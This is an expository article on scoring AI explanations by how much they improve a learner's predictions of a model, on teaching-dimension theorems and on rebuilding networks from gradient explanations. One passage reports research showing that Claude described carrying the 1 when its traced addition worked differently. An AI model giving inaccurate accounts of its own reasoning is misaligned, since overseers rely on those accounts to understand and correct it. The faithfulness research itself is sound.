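# Measuring explanations by how well they teach a learner to predict a model

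## What it means to score an explanation by what a learner gains

Machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs by rules that no person wrote down. A bank's model may take an applicant's record and return "approve" or "refuse", while the staff who run it know little more than how often it has been right. Researchers in explainable AI try to explain such outputs with, for example, a heat map over the parts of an input that counted most, a short rule, or a paragraph of English. They still disagree about what makes one explanation better than another. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that much of the field's evaluation amounted to "you'll know it when you see it".

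One proposal treats explaining as a kind of teaching. A learner receives an explanation and then predicts the model's outputs on inputs the learner has not seen. The explanation's score is how much better the learner predicts than it would have without the explanation, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is elegant or sounds right.

The exam involves a target model, an explainer and a learner. The target model is the model being explained, and its decision function, f, maps its inputs to outputs. The explainer knows f, or can at least run the model on any input. The learner may be a person or a program. It starts with a model class, which is the set of decision functions it considers possible (called a "concept class" in learning theory), and with prior beliefs about which of them are likely.

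Write g₀ for the learner's way of predicting without the explanation, and g_E for its way of predicting after explanation E. Then:

- The simulation accuracy of g, written A(g), is the share of test inputs x on which g(x) = f(x).
- The simulation gain of E is A(g_E) − A(g₀).

Teaching efficiency is how much the learner's prediction improves for a given cost of explanation. The cost can be a number of examples or a number of bits. (A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Picking one item out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits.)

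The learner is scored on whether it predicts the target model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the bank's model refuses a qualified applicant, the learner is correct if it predicts the refusal.

### A loan cut-off, taught four ways

Suppose applicants have scores from 1 to 1,000, and the target model approves everyone at 620 or above. The learner starts with the information that there is a cut-off, and treats all 1,000 scores as equally likely to be it. With no explanation, its best guess is the middle, around 500. It then predicts the wrong decision for the 120 scores from 500 to 619, so if the test applicants are spread evenly, its simulation accuracy is already 88%.

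Machine teaching is the study of how to choose data for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. Its standard example is a cut-off on a line. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) and *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) both open with it.

A batch of random past applicants with their outcomes is the easiest thing to arrange. It leaves the learner unsure only about the scores between the highest refused and the lowest approved, and after m examples this stretch averages about 2/(m+1) of the range. (Zhu gives 1/(m+1), which is the average distance between neighbouring examples. The stretch around the cut-off averages about twice that, because a long stretch is more likely than a short one to contain the cut-off.) Nine examples leave roughly 200 scores undecided, and 99 leave roughly 20. A learner that places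 its boundary in the middle of the stretch gets about a quarter of it wrong, so nine examples are enough for a simulation accuracy of about 95%. Being certain of the cut-off takes many more examples, because the learner must see both 619 and 620, which requires 1,500 random applicants on average.

A learner that can choose its own questions does far better. It asks about an input of 500 and is told "refused", then asks about 750 and is told "approved". Each answer rules out half of the remaining cut-offs, so ten questions are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

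An explainer who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, a score of 619 that was refused and a score of 620 that was approved. Any other cut-off would get one of them wrong. These two examples are a teaching set, a set of labelled examples that rules out every decision function this learner considers possible except the target model's. The explainer would still need only two examples if there were a million possible scores.

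Or the explainer could just say "620".

| What the learner gets | Labelled examples | Bits from the explainer | Scores left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random applicants | 99 | about 1,090 | about 20 |
| Answers to its own halving questions | 10 | 10 | none |
| The two applicants either side of the cut-off | 2 | about 22 | none |
| The cut-off itself | 0 | about 10 | none |

A labelled example takes about 10 bits for the score and one for the outcome, so two examples take 22 bits, while naming the cut-off takes 10. The other 12 bits are needed because the explainer is using examples to teach a learner that takes each one at face value. Such a learner cannot tell that 620 is the *lowest* approved score until it has also seen 619 refused. With halving, the learner's own rule determines the questions, so the explainer sends only ten yes-or-no answers, which together give the cut-off in binary.

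The chosen pair uses two examples and 22 bits, while halving uses ten examples and ten bits, so which method is more efficient depends on the unit. Counting examples is sensible when each one takes a minute of a person's attention, and counting bits is sensible when the question is how much information has to pass from explainer to learner.

The table also omits what the learner already knows. "620" works as an explanation only because both sides agreed beforehand that the number would stand for a cut-off on the score. It would mean nothing to someone who didn't know that the score matters. The learner's model class is prior knowledge that isn't counted as part of the explanation, so a short explanation may be short because the learner already had most of the information.

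### What else moves the score

The same two examples can fail to teach a different learner. If the learner thinks the bank might approve only a band of scores and reject applicants at the top as well, then after seeing 619 and 620 it still can't tell where between 620 and 1,000 the band ends. The explainer has to add a third example (1,000, approved). A learner that rules nothing out needs all 1,000 outcomes. Learning theorists call the size of the smallest teaching set the teaching dimension, and it depends on both the function and the model class.

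Even two learners with the same model class can learn different things from the same example. Zhu and colleagues show this with a target line y = 2x. One example, x = 1 and y = 2, is enough to teach the line to a learner that uses ordinary least squares. A learner that uses ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero, gets a slope of 1 from that example if the penalty weight is 1. To teach it the right slope with one example at x = 1, the teacher has to show y = 4, which isn't on the line and would teach the least-squares learner the wrong slope.

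The test inputs matter just as much. If all the test applicants score above 700, the learner gets every one right before it hears anything, and the gain from a perfect explanation is zero. If they all fall between 500 and 619, the same explanation takes the learner from 0% to 100%. Something similar happens with real explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had people learn to predict image classifiers with and without heat maps, and divided accuracy with the explanation by accuracy without it. One heat-map method, GradCAM, scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves that the classifier told apart by their backgrounds, and 1.10 on plant leaves. On a set of photographs of which the classifier had got half wrong, it scored 0.90: people did worse with the heat maps than with nothing. It is hard to say what "the" score of GradCAM would be. (Dividing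 instead of subtracting is a further choice. The loan learner's rise from 88% to 100% is a gain of 12 points, or a ratio of 1.14.)

The gain also depends on how well the learner predicts without explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), a program learned to predict a target model with or without explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each input. With 32 training examples, the explanations raised accuracy by 16.1 percentage points. With 1,000, accuracy with explanations reached 100%, but the gain was only 11.3 points because accuracy without them had risen to 88.7%. A strong learner may start with high accuracy even without examples. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the task and the class names, and on several datasets they still matched the target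 model more than 70% of the time. The target model was wrong on half of the test items, so a learner that always gave the correct label would have matched it only 50% of the time. The language models must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the target model, even without explanations.

The score can also be misleading if the learner sees explanations during the test. Suppose the bank attaches a note to each application, such as "refused, score too low". A learner that reads the notes can predict every decision without knowing where the cut-off is. This problem is called leakage, because the explanation gives away the output it accompanies. Leakage can be less obvious. The importance values from SHAP, another popular method, add up by definition to the model's prediction, so a learner can work out the prediction by adding them, without understanding the model. The LIME explanations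 in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* also leaked information, since they included the simple model's own prediction for the input. When that was removed, accuracy fell but stayed above the baseline. Colin and colleagues avoid leakage by showing explanations only during training.

### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Since so much depends on the learner, it makes sense to put the learner into the mathematics. Zhu wrote the teacher's problem as a choice of teaching set D that minimises

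loss(learner after D, target) + effort(D).

The loss measures how far the learner is from the target after teaching. The effort includes making, delivering and absorbing the examples, and in the simplest case it is a fixed amount per example. For a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, Zhu defines the loss as −log p(target | D), which shrinks as the learner becomes more confident in the target.

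Counting examples doesn't capture how the two terms interact. In one of Zhu's cases, the learner has trouble telling similar items apart, so using two examples a distance ε apart takes effort c/ε. The teacher minimises log ε + c/ε, which is smallest at ε = c, so the best examples are some distance apart even though this leaves the cut-off a little uncertain. For a person who confuses 619 with 620, it may be better to show 600 and 640. In another case, each example takes so much effort that it is best to show none and leave the learner with its prior beliefs.

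Zhu and colleagues later gave the problem two constrained forms. The teacher can look for the lesson that takes the least effort to bring the learner's error below some limit, or for the lesson that leaves the least error within a fixed limit on effort. The second form suits comparing explanations, because without a limit on effort the longest explanation tends to score best. They also describe teaching as coding, in which the target is the message, the teaching set is the code word, and the learner is the decoder. The same examples can therefore mean different things to different learners.

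All of this assumes that the teacher knows how the learner learns. That may be true when the learner is a program, but with a person the teacher can at best guess. Zhu called the assumption strong even in the original framework.

The idea of testing explanations this way came from work on human users. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal instead showed participants an input, the model's output and an explanation, then asked them to predict the output on an altered input. They also measured each user's accuracy before showing any explanations, so they could calculate the gain. In *Evaluating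 Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues described explanation as communication from a teacher to a student, and used a trained program as the student.

### Convincing, faithful, or useful for prediction

Simulation gain is easy to confuse with two older standards for explanations, but it differs from both. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

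Plausibility is the easier of the two to separate from prediction. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy curves into two classes. A heat map on each curve was supposed to mark the part that determined the AI's classification, but for some groups the researchers shifted it to cover only 70% or 55% of the correct region. In those groups, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, yet the groups' average accuracy was 54% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Asking people whether an explanation helped would have almost entirely missed how poorly they predicted.

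(The same study is a caution against leaning too hard on prediction. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct heat maps, only 12 could name the pattern that separated the classes. The other 11 may have had the rule without the words for it, or they may have learned a trick for reading heat maps.)

Faithfulness is harder to separate, and people disagree about it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the language model Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When the researchers traced the computation, they found a different method. According to the underlying paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Combining the two results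 gave 95.

Claude's explanation of its process is wrong, but it is an excellent guide to Claude's answers, at least where Claude adds correctly, because carrying the 1 always gives the right sum. Its simulation *gain* is still close to zero for anyone who can add, since they would have predicted 95 anyway. The true account might improve predictions where Claude makes mistakes. If the rough estimate were off but the last digit were right, we would expect answers that are wrong by ten, which a learner could not predict from the schoolbook method.

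A faithful explanation can also fail to help. The complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but a person could study it for a year without getting any better at predicting the network's outputs. A program that can load and run the weights would score 100% on the same predictions.

Some researchers would still treat testing a learner's predictions as a way of measuring faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that it is a special case in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. This view has some merit if faithfulness only means agreement with the model's outputs, but it fails if faithfulness means agreement with the model's process, because different processes can produce the same outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume the opposite, that two models make the same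 predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Yet *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that small networks trained on the same task, adding numbers as on a clock face, learn qualitatively different algorithms depending on details of their design. A learner could predict such a network perfectly without knowing which algorithm it uses.

How different the algorithms are depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares a network of each kind and finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of description before they can judge whether an explanation is faithful to "the real process". They also cannot observe that process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding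 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the stand-in tests they use rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary with the task and the model. A prediction about an output is easier to check because researchers can run the target model and compare its output with the prediction.

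## Theorems on the fewest examples that identify a model

Two applicants, at 619 and 620, were enough to teach the bank's cut-off, but only to a learner who already knew that there was one. Learning theorists have studied for decades how the smallest number of examples needed to identify a model depends on what the learner assumes. They began with a learner that has no preference among the functions in a model class C. After seeing some labelled examples, it keeps only the functions in C that get all of them right. Teaching succeeds when a single function remains.

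Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and Goldman and Kearns (1995) independently defined the teaching dimension for this learner. For a single function, it is the size of the smallest teaching set, as in the loan example. For the class C, it is the largest of these values across the functions in C. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) works through the cut-offs on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. A cut-off at either end of the range needs one example and every other cut-off needs two, so the class has teaching dimension 2.

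### Allowing for one exception

Suppose the learner hears that the bank may treat one score differently from the rest, perhaps because of a typing error. Its model class now contains every cut-off and every function that matches a cut-off at all scores but one. The target model is still the plain cut-off at 620, but teaching it now takes all 1,000 examples.

The proof uses the fact that, for any score x, the class contains a function that agrees with the target model everywhere except at x. A lesson that leaves out x fits both functions equally well, so the learner keeps both. To identify the target model, a lesson must therefore include every score.

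Functions with an exception need far fewer examples. If the bank approves everyone from 620 up and also approves applicants at 300, four examples are enough: 300 approved, 618 refused, 619 refused and 620 approved. Any other cut-off would need at least two exceptions to fit these. The simplest rules in the class, those with no exception, therefore need the most examples, because one example can prove that an exception exists, but proving that there is none means going through every score. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) gives the simplest version, a class of functions on m inputs that answer "yes" to exactly one input or to none. Each "yes" function takes one example, and the function that always answers "no" takes m.

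If a function in the class differs from the target model at only one input, the examples must include that input. The size of the class matters less. The one-exception class has just under a million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions, so about 20 bits are enough to specify any of them, yet its teaching dimension is as high as possible. Adding functions to a class never lowers its teaching dimension. A learner who thinks a large neural network might behave oddly on almost any input is considering a far richer class than this one, so no short list of examples can prove to that learner what the network does everywhere.

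### Learners that settle on one function

In practice, most learners pick one function that fits the examples instead of keeping them all, and a teacher who knows how they pick can choose examples accordingly. Suppose the score can be any real number instead of only a whole number. A learner that keeps every consistent cut-off can't identify the right one from finitely many examples, because infinitely many cut-offs always lie between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one, so its teaching dimension is infinite. A support vector machine (SVM) puts its boundary midway between the closest opposing examples, so it needs only two examples, one below the cut-off and one equally far above it.

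Liu and Zhu worked out the numbers for three standard learners. Each chooses the weights θ that minimise

(sum of the losses on the examples) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The second term pulls the weights towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. The learners differ in their loss. For a label y and a weighted sum of inputs x·θ, ridge regression uses ½(x·θ − y)², the SVM uses max(0, 1 − y x·θ), and logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−y x·θ)). For the SVM and logistic regression, y is 1 or −1.

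| What the teacher wants to convey | Ridge regression | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, no offset | 1 | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖θ*‖² / 0.2785⌉ |
| Exact weights, with offset | 2 | 2⌈λ‖w*‖² / 2⌉ | 2⌈λ‖w*‖² / 0.557⌉ |
| Decision boundary, no offset | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary, with offset | – | 2 | 2 |

Here ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, θ* and w* are the non-zero target weights, and an offset is a constant added to the weighted sum. The SVM and logistic entries for exact weights with an offset may be one too high. Liu and Zhu suspect this gap is only technical.

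The SVM formula holds because, at the minimum, the examples together must exactly offset the pull towards zero. This gives λθ* = Σ gᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for any example whose margin yᵢ xᵢ·θ* is greater than 1. Taking the dot product of both sides with θ* gives λ‖θ*‖² = Σ gᵢ (yᵢ xᵢ·θ*). No term in that sum can exceed 1, so the teacher needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples. For logistic regression, an example with margin t contributes t/(1 + eᵗ), which is at most about 0.2785. For ridge regression, an example's contribution has no upper limit because the teacher can make the label as extreme as necessary, as with the false example y = 4, which taught a ridge learner the line y = 2x. With λ = 1, target weights of length 5 and no offset, ridge regression needs 1 example, the SVM needs 25 and logistic regression needs 90.

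The 25 examples in Liu and Zhu's SVM lesson are identical. The repetition makes sense for a learner that adds up the influence of each example, but a person would learn nothing from the last 24.

To predict a classifier's outputs, though, the learner doesn't need the exact weights, because multiplying them all by a positive number leaves every decision the same. The teacher can therefore aim for a very small multiple, which takes only one or two examples. The number of input features doesn't appear in the table, so two examples could teach an SVM the boundary of a linear model with a thousand features. This requires the teacher to know which algorithm the learner runs and to be free to invent inputs with any feature values. Liu and Zhu don't cover the case where the teacher must choose from a fixed pool of real cases.

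### Ruling out private codes

A teacher and learner could agree on a habit for the learner that shortens every lesson to one example. For instance, they could number any 1,000 functions on the loan scores and let the applicant with score 7 stand for function 7, and so on. The learner then sees one applicant and looks up the function. This is collusion, because the learner identifies the function from the agreed code without using the bank's decision on that applicant.

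Most later work uses a condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996 to exclude such codes. The teacher must label examples correctly, and a learner that infers f from f's teaching set must still infer f when the teacher adds any examples consistent with f. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that more support for a guess should not change the guess. The numbering code generally fails this test. Suppose functions 7 and 12 make the same decisions on applicants 7 and 12. A learner that sees both applicants has the code words for both functions and cannot tell which function the teacher means.

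The plain learner from the start of this section passes, but so do learners that need far fewer examples. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) describes one method, recursive teaching. It removes the functions with the smallest teaching sets from the class, then repeats this on the remaining functions, whose teaching sets may now be smaller because there are fewer functions to distinguish them from. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used in this process. The learner knows the order of removal and, among the functions that fit the examples, picks the one removed last.

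Suppose a bank has five applicants and approves either exactly one of them or nobody. The first layer holds the five functions that approve someone, each of which takes one example. Once those are removed, only "refuse everyone" is left, and it needs no examples. The recursive dimension is therefore 1, while the ordinary teaching dimension is 5. For the loan cut-off, removing functions in layers reduces the number of examples the hardest function needs from 1,000 to at most four. Every function with a real exception takes at most four examples, and once those functions are removed, the plain cut-offs take two, as before.

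The learner needs fewer examples because it assumes the teacher would have shown any exception. If there is an exception and the explainer is careless, dishonest, or hasn't found it, the learner will end up confident and wrong. There is a separate literature on learners who reason about a teacher's intent, including experiments with people.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how small teaching sets can get when the Goldman–Mathias condition is the only constraint on the teacher and learner. Two functions f and g clash if each fits the other's teaching set. The two teaching sets pooled together then fit both functions, and the condition would require the learner to answer both f and g, which is impossible. An acceptable assignment of teaching sets therefore contains no clashes. Conversely, if an assignment has no clashes, a learner can satisfy the condition by looking for a function that fits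 the examples and whose whole teaching set is among them. It can never find two such functions, because they would clash. The non-clashing teaching dimension is the smallest k for which some assignment without clashes uses at most k examples per function. By this argument, it can't be higher than the dimension of any other model of teaching that meets the condition, including recursive teaching.

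Their small example, put in terms of loans, has four applicants in a ring and a bank that approves two neighbours, so its function is {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} or {4,1}. Each applicant is approved under two of these functions and refused under the other two, so no single example identifies a function, and both the ordinary and the recursive dimension are 2. The non-clashing dimension is 1, because the teacher can show "1 approved" for {1,2}, "2 approved" for {2,3}, and so on round the ring. "1 approved" also fits {4,1}, but the teaching set for {4,1} is "4 approved", which doesn't fit {1,2}. The learner prefers {1,2} to {4,1} when it sees applicant 1, {4,1} to {3,4} when it sees applicant 4, and so on. These preferences form a cycle, so they can't provide the ranking that recursive teaching needs.

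Some of what this model allows may not deserve to be called teaching. If a learner rules out nothing about two applicants, a and b, there are four possible functions. Kirkpatrick and colleagues teach "neither" with "a refused", "only a" with "b refused", "only b" with "b approved", and "both" with "a approved". No two clash. But a learner that sees only a refusal for b concludes that the bank approves a, and only the agreed table supports that conclusion. Extra true examples never overturn the answer, so the method satisfies the Goldman–Mathias condition, but it is still a private code in the ordinary sense. Applied to the 1,000 scores in pairs, it teaches any function with 500 examples, half the full list. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say that no general definition of collusion exists.

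Even with this code, lessons can't be made arbitrarily short. Simon and Telle (2026) point out in *Matching based Parameters* that proving that k examples are enough requires assigning each function its own set of at most k labelled examples. The number of such sets therefore limits how many functions any model of teaching can cover with k examples.

### How teaching compares with random examples

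The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the usual measure of how hard a class of functions is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The higher it is, the more random examples a learner needs before it is probably almost right.

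Plain cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off approves the lower of two scores and refuses the higher. Allowing one exception raises the VC dimension to 3. Every pattern of decisions on three scores is within one change of a cut-off's pattern, but on four scores, ordered from lowest to highest, the pattern approve, refuse, approve, refuse is at least two changes away from every cut-off's pattern.

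| Model class | Teaching dimension | Recursive | Non-clashing | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on 1,000 scores | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-offs with at most one exception | 1,000 | at most 4 | at most 4 | 3 |
| Two neighbours in a ring of four | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All functions on m inputs | m | m | ⌈m/2⌉ | m |
| Warmuth's class (described below) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary teaching dimension is almost unrelated to the VC dimension. For the one-exception class, the teaching dimension is 1,000 and the VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension can also be the larger of the two. One example is the class of all 2ᵏ functions on k inputs, with one extra input added for each function that only that function labels positive. Showing a function's own extra input identifies it, so the teaching dimension is 1, while the VC dimension is k. Goldman and Kearns proved that the teaching dimension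 is always at least VC/log|C| and at most VC + |C| − 2^VC, an inequality that Liu and Zhu quote and call somewhat weak. For the one-exception class, it only places the teaching dimension between 1 and about a million.

The recursive teaching dimension tracks the VC dimension much more closely. Doliwa and colleagues proved that it is no higher than the VC dimension in many natural classes, including all classes of VC dimension 1 and all classes where the overlap of any two functions' approved sets is also a function's approved set. They also proved that it never exceeds the number of wrong guesses the best learner makes in the worst case when it picks the inputs and predicts each label before seeing it. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017) showed that any finite class of VC dimension d has a recursive dimension of at most about 39.4d² − 3.6d,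 which allows 150 examples when d = 2. The same bound applies to the non-clashing dimension, which can't be higher than the recursive one.

### An open conjecture and a proof that fails

Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class whose non-clashing dimension exceeds its VC dimension, and whether one exists is now a well-known open question. If none exists, a helpful teacher can teach any function in a finite class with no more examples than the class's VC dimension.

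The recursive dimension can exceed the VC dimension. Manfred Warmuth found the smallest class in which it does, and Doliwa and colleagues print it in full. The class has ten functions on five inputs. If the inputs are five applicants seated round a table, five of the functions each approve two adjacent applicants and nobody else. The other five each approve two adjacent applicants and the person opposite them.

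| Neighbours only | Non-clashing teaching set | Neighbours and the one opposite | Non-clashing teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1, 2 | {1,2,4} | 1, 4 |
| {2,3} | 2, 3 | {2,3,5} | 2, 5 |
| {3,4} | 3, 4 | {3,4,1} | 3, 1 |
| {4,5} | 4, 5 | {4,5,2} | 4, 2 |
| {5,1} | 5, 1 | {5,1,3} | 5, 3 |

(The teaching sets consist of approved applicants.)

The class has VC dimension 2 because it shatters every pair of applicants but no set of three. Any three of the five applicants are either three in a row, in which case no function approves all three, or two neighbours and the one opposite, in which case no function refuses all three.

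Of the ten functions, two approve both applicants 1 and 2, two refuse both, three approve only 1, and three approve only 2. Applicants 1 and 3 divide the functions in the same way, and by the symmetry of the table so does every other pair. Any two examples therefore fit either no function or at least two. No function has a teaching set of size two, so recursive teaching needs at least three examples to remove its first layer.

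Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, announced a proof of the conjecture for finite classes in spring 2026. They take a class of VC dimension d and look for sets of d labelled examples that fit exactly one function. They assign each such set to its function, remove those functions, and repeat with the rest. The construction depends on their Lemma 2, which states that at least one such set always exists. They argue that otherwise the VC dimension would be at least d + 1.

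Warmuth's class is a counterexample to the lemma. Its VC dimension is 2, but every set of two examples fits zero, two or three functions, so the construction stops before removing any functions. The construction is recursive teaching, because it removes functions in rounds, each with a teaching set that distinguishes it from those that remain. It would have shown that the recursive dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but Doliwa and colleagues had already disproved this in 2014. They also showed that the gap can grow without limit, because combining n copies of Warmuth's class gives a VC dimension of 2n and a recursive dimension of 3n.

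The conjecture itself holds for Warmuth's class, since the teaching sets in the table have two examples each and no two functions clash. These sets work because the preferences again go in a circle. The set for {1,2,4} also fits {3,4,1}, whose set also fits {5,1,3}, and so on through {2,3,5} and {4,5,2} back to {1,2,4}. A proof of the conjecture will have to use circles like this one.

Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, note that the question is still open. They proved the inequality for one family, in which the inputs are points in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and each function returns "yes" only for one point and the points directly linked to it. Two examples per function are always enough for this family. The previous best bound, from Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, was five.

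### Finding a small teaching set

Small teaching sets are useful only if an explainer can find them. For recursive teaching, Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that a fast algorithm can check whether one example per function is enough. For non-clashing teaching the same question is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known fast algorithm. Khazaliya and Kuske showed that it stays NP-hard even in networks without crossing lines. In *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, Ganian, Khazaliya and colleagues (2025) point out that even approximation is hard when the teacher may show only approved cases. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of 1.999 of the smallest size, because it could then distinguish a smallest size of one from a smallest size of two.

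These results assume that someone has written out the whole model class, which nobody can do for the functions a large neural network might compute. For infinite classes, *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the teaching dimension is finite. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) studies the related problem of deciding whether every function in a class has a finite teaching set. It places this problem at the fourth level of the standard scale of undecidable problems, on which the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops) is at the first level.

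### What this means for explaining by examples

Explanations that rely on examples benefit from including negative ones. People often explain a category by its typical members, which are all positive examples. Suppose a bank approves either everyone or everyone but one, and the teacher shows only approved cases. Any cases shown for "everyone but applicant x" also fit "everyone", so the lesson for "everyone" must include x to avoid a clash. The same holds for every other applicant, so even the most permissive collusion-free teaching needs the full list. If the teacher could show refusals, a single one would identify any bank that had an exception. Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove a general form of this result.

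The theorems also set a stricter standard than simulation accuracy does, because the learner must identify the model exactly. Suppose the plain learner in the one-exception class sees four examples around the cut-off, with 618 and 619 refused and 620 and 621 approved. That leaves 997 functions, which are the plain cut-off and 996 versions of it with an exception somewhere else. Each agrees with the target model on at least 999 of the 1,000 scores, so whichever one the learner picks, its simulation accuracy will be at least 99.9% if the test inputs cover the scores evenly. The other 996 examples in the teaching set only raise that guarantee from 99.9% to 100%. Liu and Zhu left this kind of approximate teaching to future work, and the definition of the teaching dimension doesn't allow for it.

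The last tenth hardly matters for predicting ordinary applications, but it is all that matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank has made a secret exception for one applicant. Four well-chosen examples don't help the auditor find that out.

The bank could also skip the examples and just say "620, no exceptions". Those few words would give a learner that understands and trusts them all the information that 1,000 examples would. A learner that doesn't trust the bank can check a labelled example by running the model once, but without other information it would have to run the model on every score to check that there are no exceptions.

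## Theorems on rebuilding a model from its explanations

The teaching dimension applies when a helpful teacher picks the examples. Without such a teacher, a learner can often pick its own inputs, as it did when it found the loan cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. If it also receives an explanation with every output, and explanations convey much about the model, it should need only a few of them to rebuild the model.

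Security researchers have studied this case most closely, because a company that sells predictions may not want customers to copy its model. They call this copying "model extraction". Their usual measure of success, fidelity, is the same as simulation accuracy.

### From one gradient to a whole network

Many heat maps show a gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. A linear model, f(x) = w·x, multiplies each of its d features by a weight and adds up the results, so raising feature j by one always changes the output by wⱼ. Its gradient is therefore the list of weights at every input, and a learner can recover the entire model from one gradient. The learner would need d outputs to do the same, because each output gives only one equation in the d unknown weights.

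Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer, which compute

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0).

Each of the h hidden units is a "ReLU". On one side of a flat boundary through the input space it is off and adds nothing, and on the other side it adds a linear function of the input. The learner knows that the network has this form and how many units it has, but not the directions Aᵢ or the weights wᵢ. The gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors wᵢAᵢ for the units that are on there. It stays constant until the input crosses a boundary, when it jumps by one of these vectors. The algorithm looks for the jumps:

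1. The learner draws a random straight line through the input space. The line crosses each unit's boundary exactly once.
2. It compares the gradients at the ends and the middle of a long stretch of the line. If two of them differ, a boundary lies between them. The learner keeps halving until the stretch is so short that it almost certainly contains only one boundary.
3. It subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. All the other units cancel out, which leaves wᵢAᵢ or its negative.
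4. After h such searches, it asks for 2h outputs and solves 2h linear equations to find out on which side of its boundary each unit is on.

Step 4 is necessary because different units can produce the same jump. If the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (5, 4), a unit may have switched on and added (3, 4), or a unit that was adding (−3, −4) may have switched off.

Each search takes a number of steps proportional to log h, because the crossings on a random line are very unlikely to lie extremely close together or extremely far out. The total is at most a constant times h log h queries, however many features the input has. No method could do much better, because the network has about dh parameters and each gradient provides only d numbers, so the learner needs roughly h gradients. By the same count, a learner that sees only outputs needs at least a constant times dh of them.

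The theorem requires exact gradients. It also requires that no Aᵢ is a weighted sum of the others, so the network can't have more hidden units than input features.

A few gradients can determine a network of this kind everywhere because every unit's boundary runs across the whole input space, where a random line can't miss it. In the bank example, the teacher had to show all 1,000 scores because there might be one exception among them. A deeper network could have a similar exception, since its boundaries can enclose a small region that a random line would probably miss. Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to networks with one more layer.

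### The same cost in numbers and bits

A gradient query replaces about d output queries, but it also returns d numbers instead of one. An appendix by Milli and colleagues shows that a learner can work out a gradient from outputs alone by changing each feature slightly in turn. For these networks, the result is exact if the changes are small enough.

| Target model | Reply to each query | Queries that are enough | Numbers received |
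|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | Output | d | d |
| Linear, d features | Gradient | 1 | d |
| One hidden layer, h units | Output | O(dh log h) | O(dh log h) |
| One hidden layer, h units | Gradient | O(h log h) | O(dh log h) |

The theoretical advantage disappears when we count the individual numbers sent. Most of the gradients in a search are repeats, because the random line passes through only h + 1 regions and the gradient is constant in each. The distinct gradients contain about dh numbers in total, roughly as many as the network has parameters, so sending the weights would take about as many numbers.

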